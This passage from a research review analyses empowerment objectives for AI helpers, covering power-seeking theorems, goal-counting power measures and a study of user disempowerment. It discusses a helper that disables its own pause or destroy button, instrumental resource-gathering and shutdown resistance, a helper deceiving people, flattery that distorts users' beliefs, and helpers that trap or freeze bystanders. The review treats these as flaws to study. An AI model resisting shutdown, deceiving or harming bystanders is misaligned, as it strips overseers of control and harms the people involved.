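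Immediate choice and AvE's variance proxy are used mostly because computing power is limited. Even action entropy can be hard to estimate well. For the game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues reduced the variation in their estimates by training five versions of the recipient's policy network and using the median of their entropies.

Better data would not settle whether a helper should value surprise, how many bits of control are worth trading for one bit of reliability, or whether variety in the helper's own behaviour matters. A good estimator can also be used for harm. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that reversing the sign of its objective would produce a helper that reduces a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

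Both kinds of disagreement arise over reliability. ESR can estimate mutual information without knowing how common each later state is, because that probability cancels out. The probability remains in the extra noise penalty of regularised empowerment, and estimating it is impractical when the state is an image. A designer who wants only control can therefore use the existing estimator, but one who wants reliability for its own sake would need a different one.

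## Why should more options help an agent whose goal is unknown?

A helper rewarded for increasing a recipient's options or control is useful only if these serve whatever the recipient turns out to want. The usual argument that they do is *instrumental convergence*: agents with very different goals often need the same things to reach them. Staying alive in a video game helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to explore it. Money and freedom of movement help with most human projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that attaining such things raises the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

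Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro and others warned that an advanced AI might gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal was, because doing so helps with nearly any goal. The same reasoning can be applied to an agent receiving help. If options are useful for nearly any goal, a helper can provide them without knowing the recipient's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues justify their measures of choice this way.

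### When most goals favour the larger set of futures

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). If the futures that follow one action contain a copy of the futures that follow another, most reward functions favour the action with the larger set.

Suppose a person stands at a fork and cannot turn back. Once they reach the library, café or garden, they stay there for good.

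```
start --left---> porch ---> library
start --right--> hall  ---> café
                 hall  ---> garden
```

Now put a reward of 1 in one of the six places and 0 in the others.

| Place with the reward | Better path |
|---|---|
| Porch | Left |
| Library | Left |
| Hall | Right |
| Café | Right |
| Garden | Right |
| Start | Neither |

Right wins by three to two. For other reward functions, the proof swaps the rewards of the porch and the hall, and those of the library and the café. If left was strictly better before the swap, right is strictly better after it, because the route to the café is now worth what the route to the library was worth. Every arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so right is favoured at least as often as left, and the garden can only add to its lead.

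To define "most" in the theorem, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many arrangements favour each action.

The theorem has two conditions. First, some swap of states must turn every future on the smaller side into a future on the larger side, with the same timing and probabilities. Second, the person must be able to reach the places on either side only through the choice at the fork. If the café were one step further away than the library, the swap would fail, because an impatient person might prefer the nearer reward. Irregular randomness can also make the swap fail. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

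They prove a less demanding version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the places where they can settle matter, not the length of the route. These places must still be separate from the other places where the agent could settle. The margin can also be much larger than three to two. If the hall led to 99 rooms and every place had a different reward, left would be best in only 1% of arrangements. Similarly, most reward functions favour staying alive in the game Pac-Man, because death leads to a single final state and survival leaves thousands of possibilities.

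### What "most" leaves open for one person

The count weights every arrangement equally, but some goals are more common than others. If nine in ten visitors want the library, a helper that can open only one path should open the left one, even though most arrangements favour the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely in practice. Opening the path to the hall also does nothing for a person who wants the library, even if most other goals would have led them there.

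The case for options is much stronger when the helper adds some without removing any. A perfectly rational person can ignore a new option, so it cannot make them worse off, though a fallible person might choose it by mistake. If the helper has to remove one option to add another, people with some goals lose, and the theorem gives only a count of winners and losers.

Even a place that offers every option may be the wrong place to go. Turner and colleagues define an agent's *POWER* in a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best it could achieve from there:

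POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s, and subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. In one environment, going north leads to a POWER of 0.75 and going north-east to 0.67, yet north-east is the better choice with probability two thirds. Similarly, a hub airport may serve all three cities that people want to visit, but if two of those cities have direct flights, everyone going to them is better off flying direct.

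POWER also suggests that having many options matters less than empowerment implies. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Going from one room to two adds 1 bit of empowerment, as does going from 99 to 198, but the first change raises the average best reward from 0.5 to 0.67 and the second raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995.

Empowerment can also be too low because it is based on the state at a single future moment. Suppose a traveller has two possible lunch stops and two possible destinations. If they can choose each freely, there are four possible trips. If the lunch stop determines the destination, there are only two. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, whether the horizon ends at lunch or at the destination. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue for POWER, but add that a version of empowerment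 covering whole trajectories might fix the problem.

All of these results describe optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They concern what an agent would choose for itself, so they don't show that a helper trained to give others options will improve anyone's life.

### A theorem linking effective empowerment to reward

Myers and colleagues try to make that connection in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their theorem is

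√E ≤ (β/e) J.

E is the recipient's effective empowerment in natural units, in which 1 bit is about 0.69. J is the recipient's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, β is how strictly they follow value in the Boltzmann formula, and e is about 2.72. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the reward:

J ≥ (e/β) √E.

For a recipient with 1 bit of effective empowerment and β = 10, the average reward is at least 0.23. At β = 20 this minimum falls to 0.11, even though the recipient makes fewer mistakes. Raising effective empowerment raises the minimum, but the average reward could still fall without dropping below it.

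The theorem assumes that people's goals are spread uniformly over all ways of dividing a fixed total reward among the states. It also assumes that some behaviour can reach every state, that the recipient is Boltzmann-rational and takes the helper's behaviour into account, and that the horizon is long enough, with γ close to 1.

The proof starts from the claim that, over a long enough horizon, an action provides information about the distant future only by revealing the person's goal. Information about the goal equals action entropy minus indecision. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reflect their goal only if some actions are worth more to them than others, so informative actions are a sign that the person has something to gain.

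The claim about the distant future requires the effect of each action to fade, in addition to the stated assumption that every state is reachable. Suppose a person chooses between two rooms and can never leave the one they enter. If they choose each equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural units, and its square root is 0.83. With β = 1, the right-hand side of the theorem is at most 1/2.72 = 0.37, because the reward cannot exceed 1. The inequality therefore fails, although both rooms were reachable at the start.

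If people can instead undo every choice, a single action has less effect on states further in the future. Effective empowerment then shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, and so does the guaranteed reward. The theorem therefore gives little assurance in either case. The experiments with ESR used γ = 0.9, where the theorem may not apply at all.

The assumptions also fit real people poorly. Goals are not uniformly distributed, since hardly anyone wants a broken leg as much as a healthy one. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want, but a designer would have to know which states those are. People age, and they make choices they can't reverse. The Boltzmann formula also doesn't describe people's systematic mistakes, such as putting off a medical check-up. Even if every assumption held, one person could do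 badly, because the reward in the theorem is an average over many possible goals.

A geometric remark in the same paper also needs correcting. Each action leads to its own distribution over later states. By the paper's definition, mutual information is the *average* Kullback–Leibler divergence (d in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm) between these distributions and their average, as it was for the sticking door. The remark mistakenly uses the largest divergence instead.

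The mutual information is the average distance, and it equals the furthest distance only when the action probabilities achieve the channel's capacity. Otherwise the gap can be large. If someone goes through a working door 1% of the time, for example, the furthest distance is 6.6 bits and the mutual information is 0.08 bits. The theorem doesn't depend on the remark, but the remark describes a helper that widens the range of futures a person can reach, which fits empowerment better than the effective empowerment that ESR maximises.

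### Cannell's argument that empowerment is almost enough

Jacob Cannell makes the strongest claim for empowerment in the blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell argues that plans for almost any long-term goal begin in the same way, with staying alive and gaining knowledge, wealth and allies. If V stands for a person's true values and P for their empowerment, the claim is that the best plan for

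Σ γ^t P(s_t)

approaches the best plan for

Σ γ^t V(s_t)

as γ approaches 1. An AI that empowers people now would then serve whatever they come to value later, without having to learn those values in detail.

Empowerment is appealing partly because an AI's learned model of human values may be wrong. Human values change over time, so the model's errors grow the further ahead the AI plans. Cannell treats empowerment as a way to prepare for the widest possible uncertainty about future values. Cannell also argues that evolution gave people curiosity, a sense of fun and a desire for status because these tend to increase empowerment, so a helper that maximised empowerment would preserve much of what people care about. The "almost" in Cannell's title refers to short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, which the AI would have to learn separately.

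This is a serious argument for including empowerment in a helper's objective, especially when the helper has to plan decades ahead for people whose wishes will change. But Cannell's claim about plans goes well beyond what Turner and colleagues proved. They proved results about how many arrangements of rewards favour an action, whereas in Cannell's formula the plans themselves become the same for a wide class of values. The airport example shows how a goal and the options for reaching it can call for different actions.

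The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people want fun and an end to suffering for their own sake, even if evolution favoured these desires because they were useful. A helper that valued fun only as a source of empowerment could drop it once it found a more effective source.

### Goals that use up options

Many goals require people to give up options. Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to obstruct choices like having a child, after which a family can travel to fewer places on holiday. Commenters on Cannell's post added the examples of tourists on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who tie themselves to a tree. The copilot that hovered instead of landing is a simple case of the same problem.

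In the fork example, the hall is useful because it leads to the café and the garden. If the person could wait in the hall, they would have options for as long as they stayed, and none once they sat down in the café. A helper rewarded for the person's options would keep them in the hall.

A longer horizon solved the blocked-corridor problem because the recipient could walk back out, but it makes things worse when an option is gone once someone uses it. Suppose a person has saved enough for any one of 16 holidays and cannot save that much again. While they keep the money, they have 4 bits of options each year.

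| Discount factor | Total if they never go | Total if they go after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 bits | 26 bits |
| 0.99 | 400 bits | 38 bits |

In both rows the helper prefers that they never go, and the more weight it gives to the future, the more it loses if they do. Charlie Steiner made this objection in a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, adding that the helper would do best to turn people into beings who want power as an end in itself. He compared human values to rivers that all run into the same ocean, where no trace of their separate sources remains.

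Cannell answers that much of what looks like spending empowerment converts it into another kind, as when money spent on an evening with friends strengthens a friendship. Cannell attributes the copilot's hovering to too short a horizon, since a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would keep more options by landing. Cannell also argues that the AI would have no reason to change people's long-term goals, because empowerment serves those goals whatever they are.

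The answer about conversion covers many everyday cases, and the one about fuel is right for a pilot who can take off again. Neither answer covers the person with savings for a single holiday, or anyone whose main aim in life can be done only once. The denial also seems mistaken. Spending savings leaves a person with fewer options later, so a helper that maximises later options has a reason to talk them out of it.

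One possible remedy is for the helper to maximise the empowerment people have on a fixed date, then leave them to use it as they like. Its objective would not depend on what they did afterwards, but it could still discourage them from having children or taking holidays before that date.

The hardest case commenters raised was a person who decides to die after a very long life. Cannell agrees that a helper maximising only that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, and thinks an AI with the right values would prevent suicide too. Another commenter objected that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the moral choice. This is a dispute about values, and the empowerment objective commits the helper to opposing the person's decision, whoever is right.

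### Control without understanding

Another objection is about whether people understand the control they have. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have an enormous effect but no idea which action led to which result.

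If a helper scrambled the keys on someone's keyboard without telling them the new layout, each key would still produce a distinct letter. Mutual information doesn't depend on which action goes with which result, so the typist's empowerment over the text would be unchanged.

*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of real conversations with an AI assistant, examines this more personal kind of loss. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. By this definition, a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values can be empowered, because the definition concerns what happens to people within their circumstances. The empowerment objective instead measures how much those circumstances allow.

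The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the ratings mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

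Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

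The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgments. These figures probably understate the harm, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The rates are low, but the researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

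An objective that measures control over outward states, such as where a person can go or what they can send, would miss most of these harms.

| Harm | Example from the study | Empowerment over outward states | Effective empowerment over outward states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | Unchanged at first | Could rise or fall |
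| Distorted value judgments | The assistant pronounces someone "toxic" and tells the user what to do about the relationship | Unchanged | Could rise or fall |
| Distorted actions | The user sends romantic messages that the assistant wrote, word for word | Unchanged | Falls, once we know what the assistant wrote |

Empowerment doesn't change when a user copies the assistant's message, because they could still have written their own. Effective empowerment falls if the user always sends what the assistant writes, because, given the assistant's text, the user's action then has no entropy and cannot carry any information about the result. But it would fall just as much if the message said exactly what the user meant.

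Adding the person's beliefs to the state would not solve the problem, and could make it worse. Suppose a user can suggest any of four explanations for a strange coincidence. The user has 2 bits of control over what they end up believing if the assistant agrees with whichever explanation they suggest, and none if it always leads them to the true one. An assistant rewarded for increasing the user's control would therefore learn to flatter, and *Who's in Charge?* identifies flattering agreement as the most common way assistants distorted users' view of reality.

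A better fix is to measure what people can achieve given how they actually plan. Cannell suggests that versions of empowerment for human-level agents would probably need to account for planning ability. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that uses the best policy an agent knows about for each goal, instead of the best one that exists. They point out that some policy would have a person pick a winning lottery ticket, but that this doesn't give the person the power to win the lottery.

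With this version, a scrambled keyboard would reduce a person's power, and so would a false belief that led them to plan badly. Pushing someone into values that are not their own might not reduce it at all, because an average over possible goals doesn't depend on which of those goals the person holds.

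## Does counting attainable goals measure help better than entropy does?

Whether people get what they want depends partly on how well they plan and on whether their actions affect anything they might want. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment, measured as channel capacity, reflects neither. They propose counting the goals a person could attain, allowing for mistakes. The helper still doesn't try to work out which goal the person has. An earlier version of the proposal, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), included a small experiment. The new measure fixes some faults of empowerment, but it depends heavily on which goals the designer lists, and under it the helper has a reason to stop people from destroying the helper.

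### From attainable goals to bits of power

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the library. The helper has a list of goals that people might have and a model of how a person would act in pursuit of each one. The person's *capability* C(s,g) is the discounted probability that they would attain goal g from state s if they pursued it. It is 1 if the goal already holds in s. Otherwise

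C(s,g) = γ E[C(s',g)],

where the average is over the possible next states, given the person's behaviour and the helper's policy. If the episode ends without the goal, C is zero. *Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ, which is above 1, plays the same part as in regularised empowerment, and Heitzig and Potham again prefer ζ = 2.

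If a person can attain any of k goals immediately and with certainty, every capability is 1, the sum is k, and their power is log₂ k bits. If each goal takes one step, discounting with γ = 0.99 lowers their power by only 0.03 bits.

In the sticking door example, suppose the goals are the two sides of the door and there is no discounting. The person can always stay on the near side and has an even chance of reaching the far side, so their power is log₂(1 + ¼) = 0.32 bits. This happens to equal their empowerment, and repairing the door raises both to 1 bit. The two measures can thus agree about a simple obstacle, but they differ when people make mistakes or when their control serves none of the listed goals.

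### Why the formula has this form

Heitzig and Potham derive individual power from conditions that they think any measure of power should meet. All goals must count alike, and raising the capability C to attain any goal must raise power. If a goal is equally attainable in two states, it must not affect which state ranks higher. These conditions imply that power is an increasing function of a sum over goals, Σ f(C), with the same f for every goal. Adding an unattainable goal must not change power, so f(0) = 0.

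Delaying every goal equally multiplies all the capabilities by the same factor, and this must not change how two states rank. Only power functions, C^ζ, keep the ranking unchanged. The condition that favours reliability requires the exponent ζ to be above 1. Suppose a person's chances of attaining two goals change from 40% and 60% to 30% and 70%. The sum of C^ζ stays at 1 with ζ = 1, but rises from 0.52 to 0.58 with ζ = 2.

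The logarithm comes from the condition that power over two unrelated situations should add up. The chance of attaining a particular goal in each is the product of the two chances, so the sums multiply and their logarithms add. (Discounting breaks this rule. Two goals that are each one step away have a joint capability of γ, while the product of their capabilities is γ².)

The conditions on C itself leave more freedom, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest formula that fits. Their rule that the present state always counts as one attained goal does not apply in several of their examples or in the next few calculations, which count only final outcomes as goals.

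### How many options to offer

Suppose the helper can offer a person any number k of options, each leading to a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational, and the option they want is worth 1 to them and the others 0. They pick the right one with probability

C = e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1).

Every goal on the menu has this capability, so the sum is kC^ζ. An extra option raises k but lowers C. The logarithm of the sum is highest where 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives

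k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is about 19.

| Options | Chance that the person gets what they want | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.51 |

Empowerment keeps rising because it assumes that the person could use every option perfectly. A helper that maximised it would keep adding options.

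The goal-based helper stops adding options, but arguably too late. At the menu size that maximizes its objective, the person's chance of success is about (ζ − 1)/ζ. With ζ = 2 that is roughly half, however careful the person is, because the helper gives more careful people longer menus. For the person with β = 3 to get what they want nine times in ten, ζ would have to be about 10, which would shrink the menu to two options.

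Human error alone doesn't limit the menu's length either. With ζ = 1, the sum of capabilities rises from 10 at 19 options to 17 at 100, so the limit comes from combining error with the preference for reliability. Someone whose favourite appears only on the long menu could reasonably prefer it. The model also assumes that people are equally likely to pick any wrong option, whereas they can skip whole pages of a well-organised menu.

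### Confirmation and commitments

Human error also gives the helper a reason to check before acting. In one example, a person wants the helper to do A or B but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The helper acts after k matching answers in a row, and starts again if they disagree. The person's capability for either goal is

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k ÷ [1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)].

The numerator is the discounted chance of k correct answers, and the denominator accounts for starting over. With a 10% error rate and γ = 0.99, C is 0.891 for one answer, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three, so the helper requires two answers, the original order and one confirmation. (Heitzig and Potham say in their 2025 version that the helper would ask back twice, but the later proof shows that it would ask only once.) A helper that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask.

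This calculation assumes that the helper values only present power. A helper that also values later power has a second reason to delay an irreversible action, since the person can still change their mind until the helper acts. Heitzig and Potham argue that the helper must eventually obey, because the person has no capability to attain a goal that the helper never carries out.

That argument doesn't solve the problem of goals that use up options. When the person who has saved enough for one of 16 holidays takes one, their individual power falls from about 4 bits to 0, so a patient helper still has a reason to discourage the trip.

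The measure is better at explaining why a helper should tell people what it will do. Suppose the helper can perform task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. The table assumes that the person presses the right button 90% of the time if the helper has labelled the buttons, and guesses otherwise.

| What the helper does | Capability for A | Capability for B | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
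| Labels the buttons and does as they say | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Does A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to unlabelled buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The person's empowerment, by contrast, is 1 bit with or without labels.

Because it favors reliability, the same arithmetic can lead the helper to take away a choice that the person would use fairly well. If the person would press the right labelled button only 70% of the time, the sum is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, which is less than the 1 that the helper gets by doing A unasked. If the person is equally likely to want either task, doing A lowers their chance of getting the one they want from 70% to 50%.

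The 2025 version strengthens the helper's incentive to commit by modelling people as if they expected the worst action that the helper had not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say that this assumption is meant to create the incentive and not to be realistic. The helper therefore plans with a model of people that its designers know to be wrong.

### A helper that prevents its own destruction

In another example, the helper controls whether two buttons work. One pauses the helper until the person presses it again, and the other destroys the helper. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because it gives them one more thing to decide. While the helper is off, the person loses the value of its assistance. The helper expects the person to press the pause button with a fixed probability p at each step, and the destroy button with probability q.

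Heitzig and Potham simulate a case in which the person has a baseline power of 100 bits with the helper's assistance and 90 without it. The pause button adds 1 bit per step to the person's power but removes about 10p bits through lost assistance. When its discount factor is 0.99, the helper leaves the button working if p is below about 1/11 and disables it otherwise.

Destruction means a loss of 10 bits at every later step, so the helper tolerates much less risk of it. If p is 5%, the approximate formula implies that the helper would leave the destroy button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about once in 1,000 steps.

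This is a serious safety problem because people need an off switch most when the helper is wrong about the world or its own usefulness, and a helper that overrates its usefulness is the most likely to disable the switch. If it valued its assistance at 100 bits instead of 10, it would disable even the pause button once p passed roughly 1%. The example also treats p as a fixed habit, but people who often pause a helper may have noticed a fault. This helper responds to frequent pausing by disabling the button, whereas one that inferred goals could treat each press as evidence that it was doing something unwanted.

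Heitzig and Potham describe their helper as *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it. Their result supports this only for pauses that are rare or cause little loss. They also list "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among its likely behaviours, and say it is unclear whether these are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase measured human power. That defence assumes that the measurement is right, but an off switch should protect people from errors in that measurement.

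The problem might be reduced if the helper planned, as they suggest, for a small chance that it will break down or begin to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to keep people from becoming dependent on it, so that losing it would do less harm. A working destroy button would also be valuable against a corrupted helper. They have not analysed the two buttons under this change.

They also suggest having a helper assist someone in the ordinary way but take only actions that keep long-term human power from falling below its current level. This probably wouldn't protect the destroy button, because the current level already includes the helper's assistance. Putting the off switch beyond the helper's control would be a more direct solution, but nothing in the objective makes the helper accept that.

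The objective can also reward deception. Suppose people would fish less if they believed most others were already holding back, and the larger fish stock would let everyone do more. The helper could gain by telling them that others are holding back, even if this were false. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the helper's model predicts.

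They also acknowledge that the helper may gain power faster than people do, for example by doing research that only it can fully understand. The objective counts only human power, so this gap doesn't affect the helper's score. They consider it debatable whether the gap matters if people are also gaining power. The gap would matter if the helper turned out to be faulty, because a more powerful helper would be harder to stop.

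### Which goals count

All the goals on the list count equally, so the designer's values affect the measure through the choice of goals. As an example, the table shows the individual power, ignoring discounting, of the person in a room who can have either ten switches for coloured lights or one switch that opens the door.

| Goals on the list | With the ten light switches (bits) | With the door switch (bits) |
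|---|---|---|
| Being inside the room, being outside it | 0 | 1 |
| Every combination of lights and location | 10 | 1 |

The helper installs the door switch when given the short list of goals, but with the detailed list it makes the same mistake as a helper that maximises empowerment. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version, the short list has four goals. Over three steps, a panel of seven switches gives the person 9 bits of empowerment but makes none of the goals attainable, while an interface that makes all four attainable gives 3.7 bits.

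Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals can be distorted, because its designer may divide some goals more finely than others. They consider counting every state as a possible goal instead of using a list. This removes one source of bias but brings back the preference for the lights. A similar problem also remains, because someone still has to decide how much detail to include in the description of the world.

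The case for counting goals is stronger when controls produce the wrong outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two possible goals that gives people what they aim for 90% of the time and otherwise fails. They then swap the outcomes, so that anyone aiming for one goal can only get the other. As with the scrambled keyboard, mutual information doesn't change. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. But the chance of attaining that goal falls from 90% to zero, and individual power falls with it.

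They also prove a link in the other direction. If a person can attain any of N goals with certainty, and no outcome satisfies two of them, their empowerment is at least log₂ N bits. A helper that makes many such goals attainable therefore also gives the person at least that much empowerment.

A designer could also give likelier goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham propose replacing the plain sum with an average over goals, weighted by probabilities that the helper updates as it watches people. If nine in ten visitors want the library, the route there would count for more than the routes to the café and the garden. The faster the helper updates, the further it would move from goal-free help toward an assistance game. This seems the most promising way to use evidence about what people want without relying on it completely, though it brings back some errors from goal inference.

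### What the helper has to know, and the evidence so far

To calculate individual power, the helper needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a model of how people would pursue each goal, and the list of goals. Empowerment doesn't require the last two. The helper's choices depend heavily on its model of people. If it took β to be 4 when it was 3, it would offer about 54 options instead of 19, and the person would get what they wanted only 27% of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which convenient but inaccurate models make the helper's plans look better than they are.

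Their precaution is the randomness described earlier, which they call *soft* maximisation. Even this may be hard to arrange if the helper is built from a language model. In an online comment, Heitzig describes a bot running on Claude Opus 4.6 whose written instructions told it to increase human empowerment but explicitly not to maximise it. The bot often told people that it was trying to maximise human empowerment. This is only an anecdote about what a bot said, but it helps explain why Heitzig would rather have programmers write the decision rule themselves. The rule would first discard actions that carry more than a small risk of reducing human power, then choose softly among the rest using scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

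The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and its results about menus, confirmation, commitments and the two buttons are proofs and calculations for toy problems. It assumes that the world is finite and never returns to an earlier state, which avoids a technical problem in the 2025 version. That version allows states to repeat, and its equations for the person's behaviour can have up to three solutions even with only two states, so the helper's model of the person may not be unique.

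The 2025 version includes an experiment in a small grid, where a simulated person can't open a locked door to reach part of the grid. Every open cell counts as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the helper learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way, so the objective can produce a sensible sequence of actions without a reward for any of them. The experiment doesn't show that counting goals works better than entropy, because it had no helper trained on another objective, and helpers trained on the choice measures had already learned to hold doors open and keep passages clear.

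Heitzig and Potham promise a companion paper with faster algorithms and experiments, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Empowerment is further along, since Ji and colleagues can already estimate it in a game as large as Crafter. Independent criticism is also scarce. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who decline to call either measure a safe objective, make the most detailed comparison of the two, but Heitzig is a co-author. Heitzig and Potham ask outside researchers to look for ways their approach could fail.

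## What happens to others when a helper empowers one person?

A helper that moves a box out of one person's way may put it in someone else's. Most of the objectives described so far count only the recipient's options or control, so the helper is not penalized for trapping a third person, the *bystander*.

Assistants already affect bystanders outside grid worlds. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants designed around a single user. The other people involved might share the assistant or never have used it. For example, an assistant could reveal one user's stored data to another, or treat a third person's speech as the user's own. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't show how often such harm occurs. These risks mostly concern privacy and authority. Yang and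 colleagues study a more physical risk, in which a helper gives one person more control over their surroundings and leaves another with less.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

Yang and colleagues define *bystander disempowerment* as a fall in the bystander's effective empowerment relative to what it would be with a reference helper. If J_B is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over time, the loss is

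D = J_B(reference helper) − J_B(actual helper).

Suppose a bystander in a hallway one cell wide is equally likely to go left, go right or stay put. Each action has a different result, so the bystander's effective empowerment over the next step is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the helper leaves an immovable box on the bystander's right, going right and staying put have the same result, and the bystander's effective empowerment falls to 0.92 bits. This is about 0.67 bits less than it would be with a reference helper that keeps the hallway clear.

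People and machines can also compete for control when nobody is trying to help. Shah and colleagues simulated two agents joined by a tendon, each maximising its empowerment over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to hold itself upright and restrict the weaker one through the tendon. In another run, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. With a stronger right-hand agent, the left-hand one then kept high empowerment in more of the cases where it was weak. How one agent's strength affects another therefore depends partly on whose empowerment the strong agent maximises.

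In a 2026 revision of their paper, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a helper disempowers a bystander. They call an action a *local trade-off* if it benefits the recipient and lowers the bystander's long-run empowerment by at least δ_B, compared with what the reference helper would do. Let η be the discounted sum over time of the extra probability that the actual helper takes such actions. These trade-offs reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least η × δ_B, so the bystander ends up worse off unless the helper's other actions make up for the loss. With η = 4 and δ_B = 0.5 bits, for example, the other actions would have to restore at least 2 bits.

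This sum can count the same harm several times, because the loss from each action already covers the whole future. Suppose a box blocks the bystander's hallway and gives the recipient more room. The reference helper would clear the hallway at once, giving the bystander 1 more bit at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bystander loses 9 bits in total if the helper never moves the box. But the sum counts a new 9-bit loss at each step the box stays there, and these losses add up to 90 bits. Measuring each loss as though the reference helper took over after that one action would avoid most of the repetition. As it stands, the theorem is more useful for understanding how disempowerment arises than for estimating its size.

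### How often helpers harmed the bystander

The first version of the paper, from 2025, used four hand-built grids. In one, the recipient started trapped behind a box, and the bystander's way out was a narrow hallway. The helper learned to push the box into the hallway, which freed the recipient but trapped the bystander. The recipient would have been just as well off if the helper had stepped aside. The helper could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward gave it no incentive to do so.

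Making the helper less capable did not prevent this. In a second grid, where the helper could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the recipient less than before but harmed the bystander about as much. In a third, the helper had no body and could move any box, and it still disempowered the bystander.

In the fourth grid, the helper could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It did this more and more as training went on, although its only reward was the recipient's empowerment. This is probably because a moving bystander sometimes occupies a cell the recipient is trying to enter, which makes the recipient's actions less reliable.

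The 2026 revision tests helpers at four levels of ability on 400 generated grid worlds. It compares a helper that maximises the recipient's empowerment with one that tries to get the recipient to its goal. The second helper is given the goal, so it is equivalent to perfect goal inference. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of layouts in which a bystander is disempowered across the four levels.

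| Helper's objective | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's empowerment | 27% | 56% |
| Recipient's goal | 49% | 96% |

The problem therefore also arises with objectives other than empowerment. A helper that knows exactly what the recipient wants can do more harm, because its objective also leaves out the bystander. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the helper's ability matters as well as its objective.

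Yang and colleagues describe four harmful behaviours. The helper may block the bystander's route, constrict the space around it, neglect it by leaving it stuck, or freeze it. Neglect can count as disempowerment because the helper is compared with one that acts at random, which will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident.

The two objectives give a helper different reasons to freeze the bystander. A bystander anywhere along the route might delay the recipient, so a helper concerned with the goal can gain by freezing it early and often. A helper concerned with empowerment looks only three steps ahead in these experiments, so it gains nothing from freezing a distant bystander. It may lose by freezing a bystander in a narrow passage, because the bystander then blocks the way.

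Using a random helper as the reference makes the power to freeze harder to assess. Suppose the helper has 14 possible actions, one of which freezes the bystander for four steps. A random helper would keep the bystander frozen roughly a fifth of the time. A helper that froze the bystander less often than that could seem to empower it, even if the bystander would have been better off with no helper.

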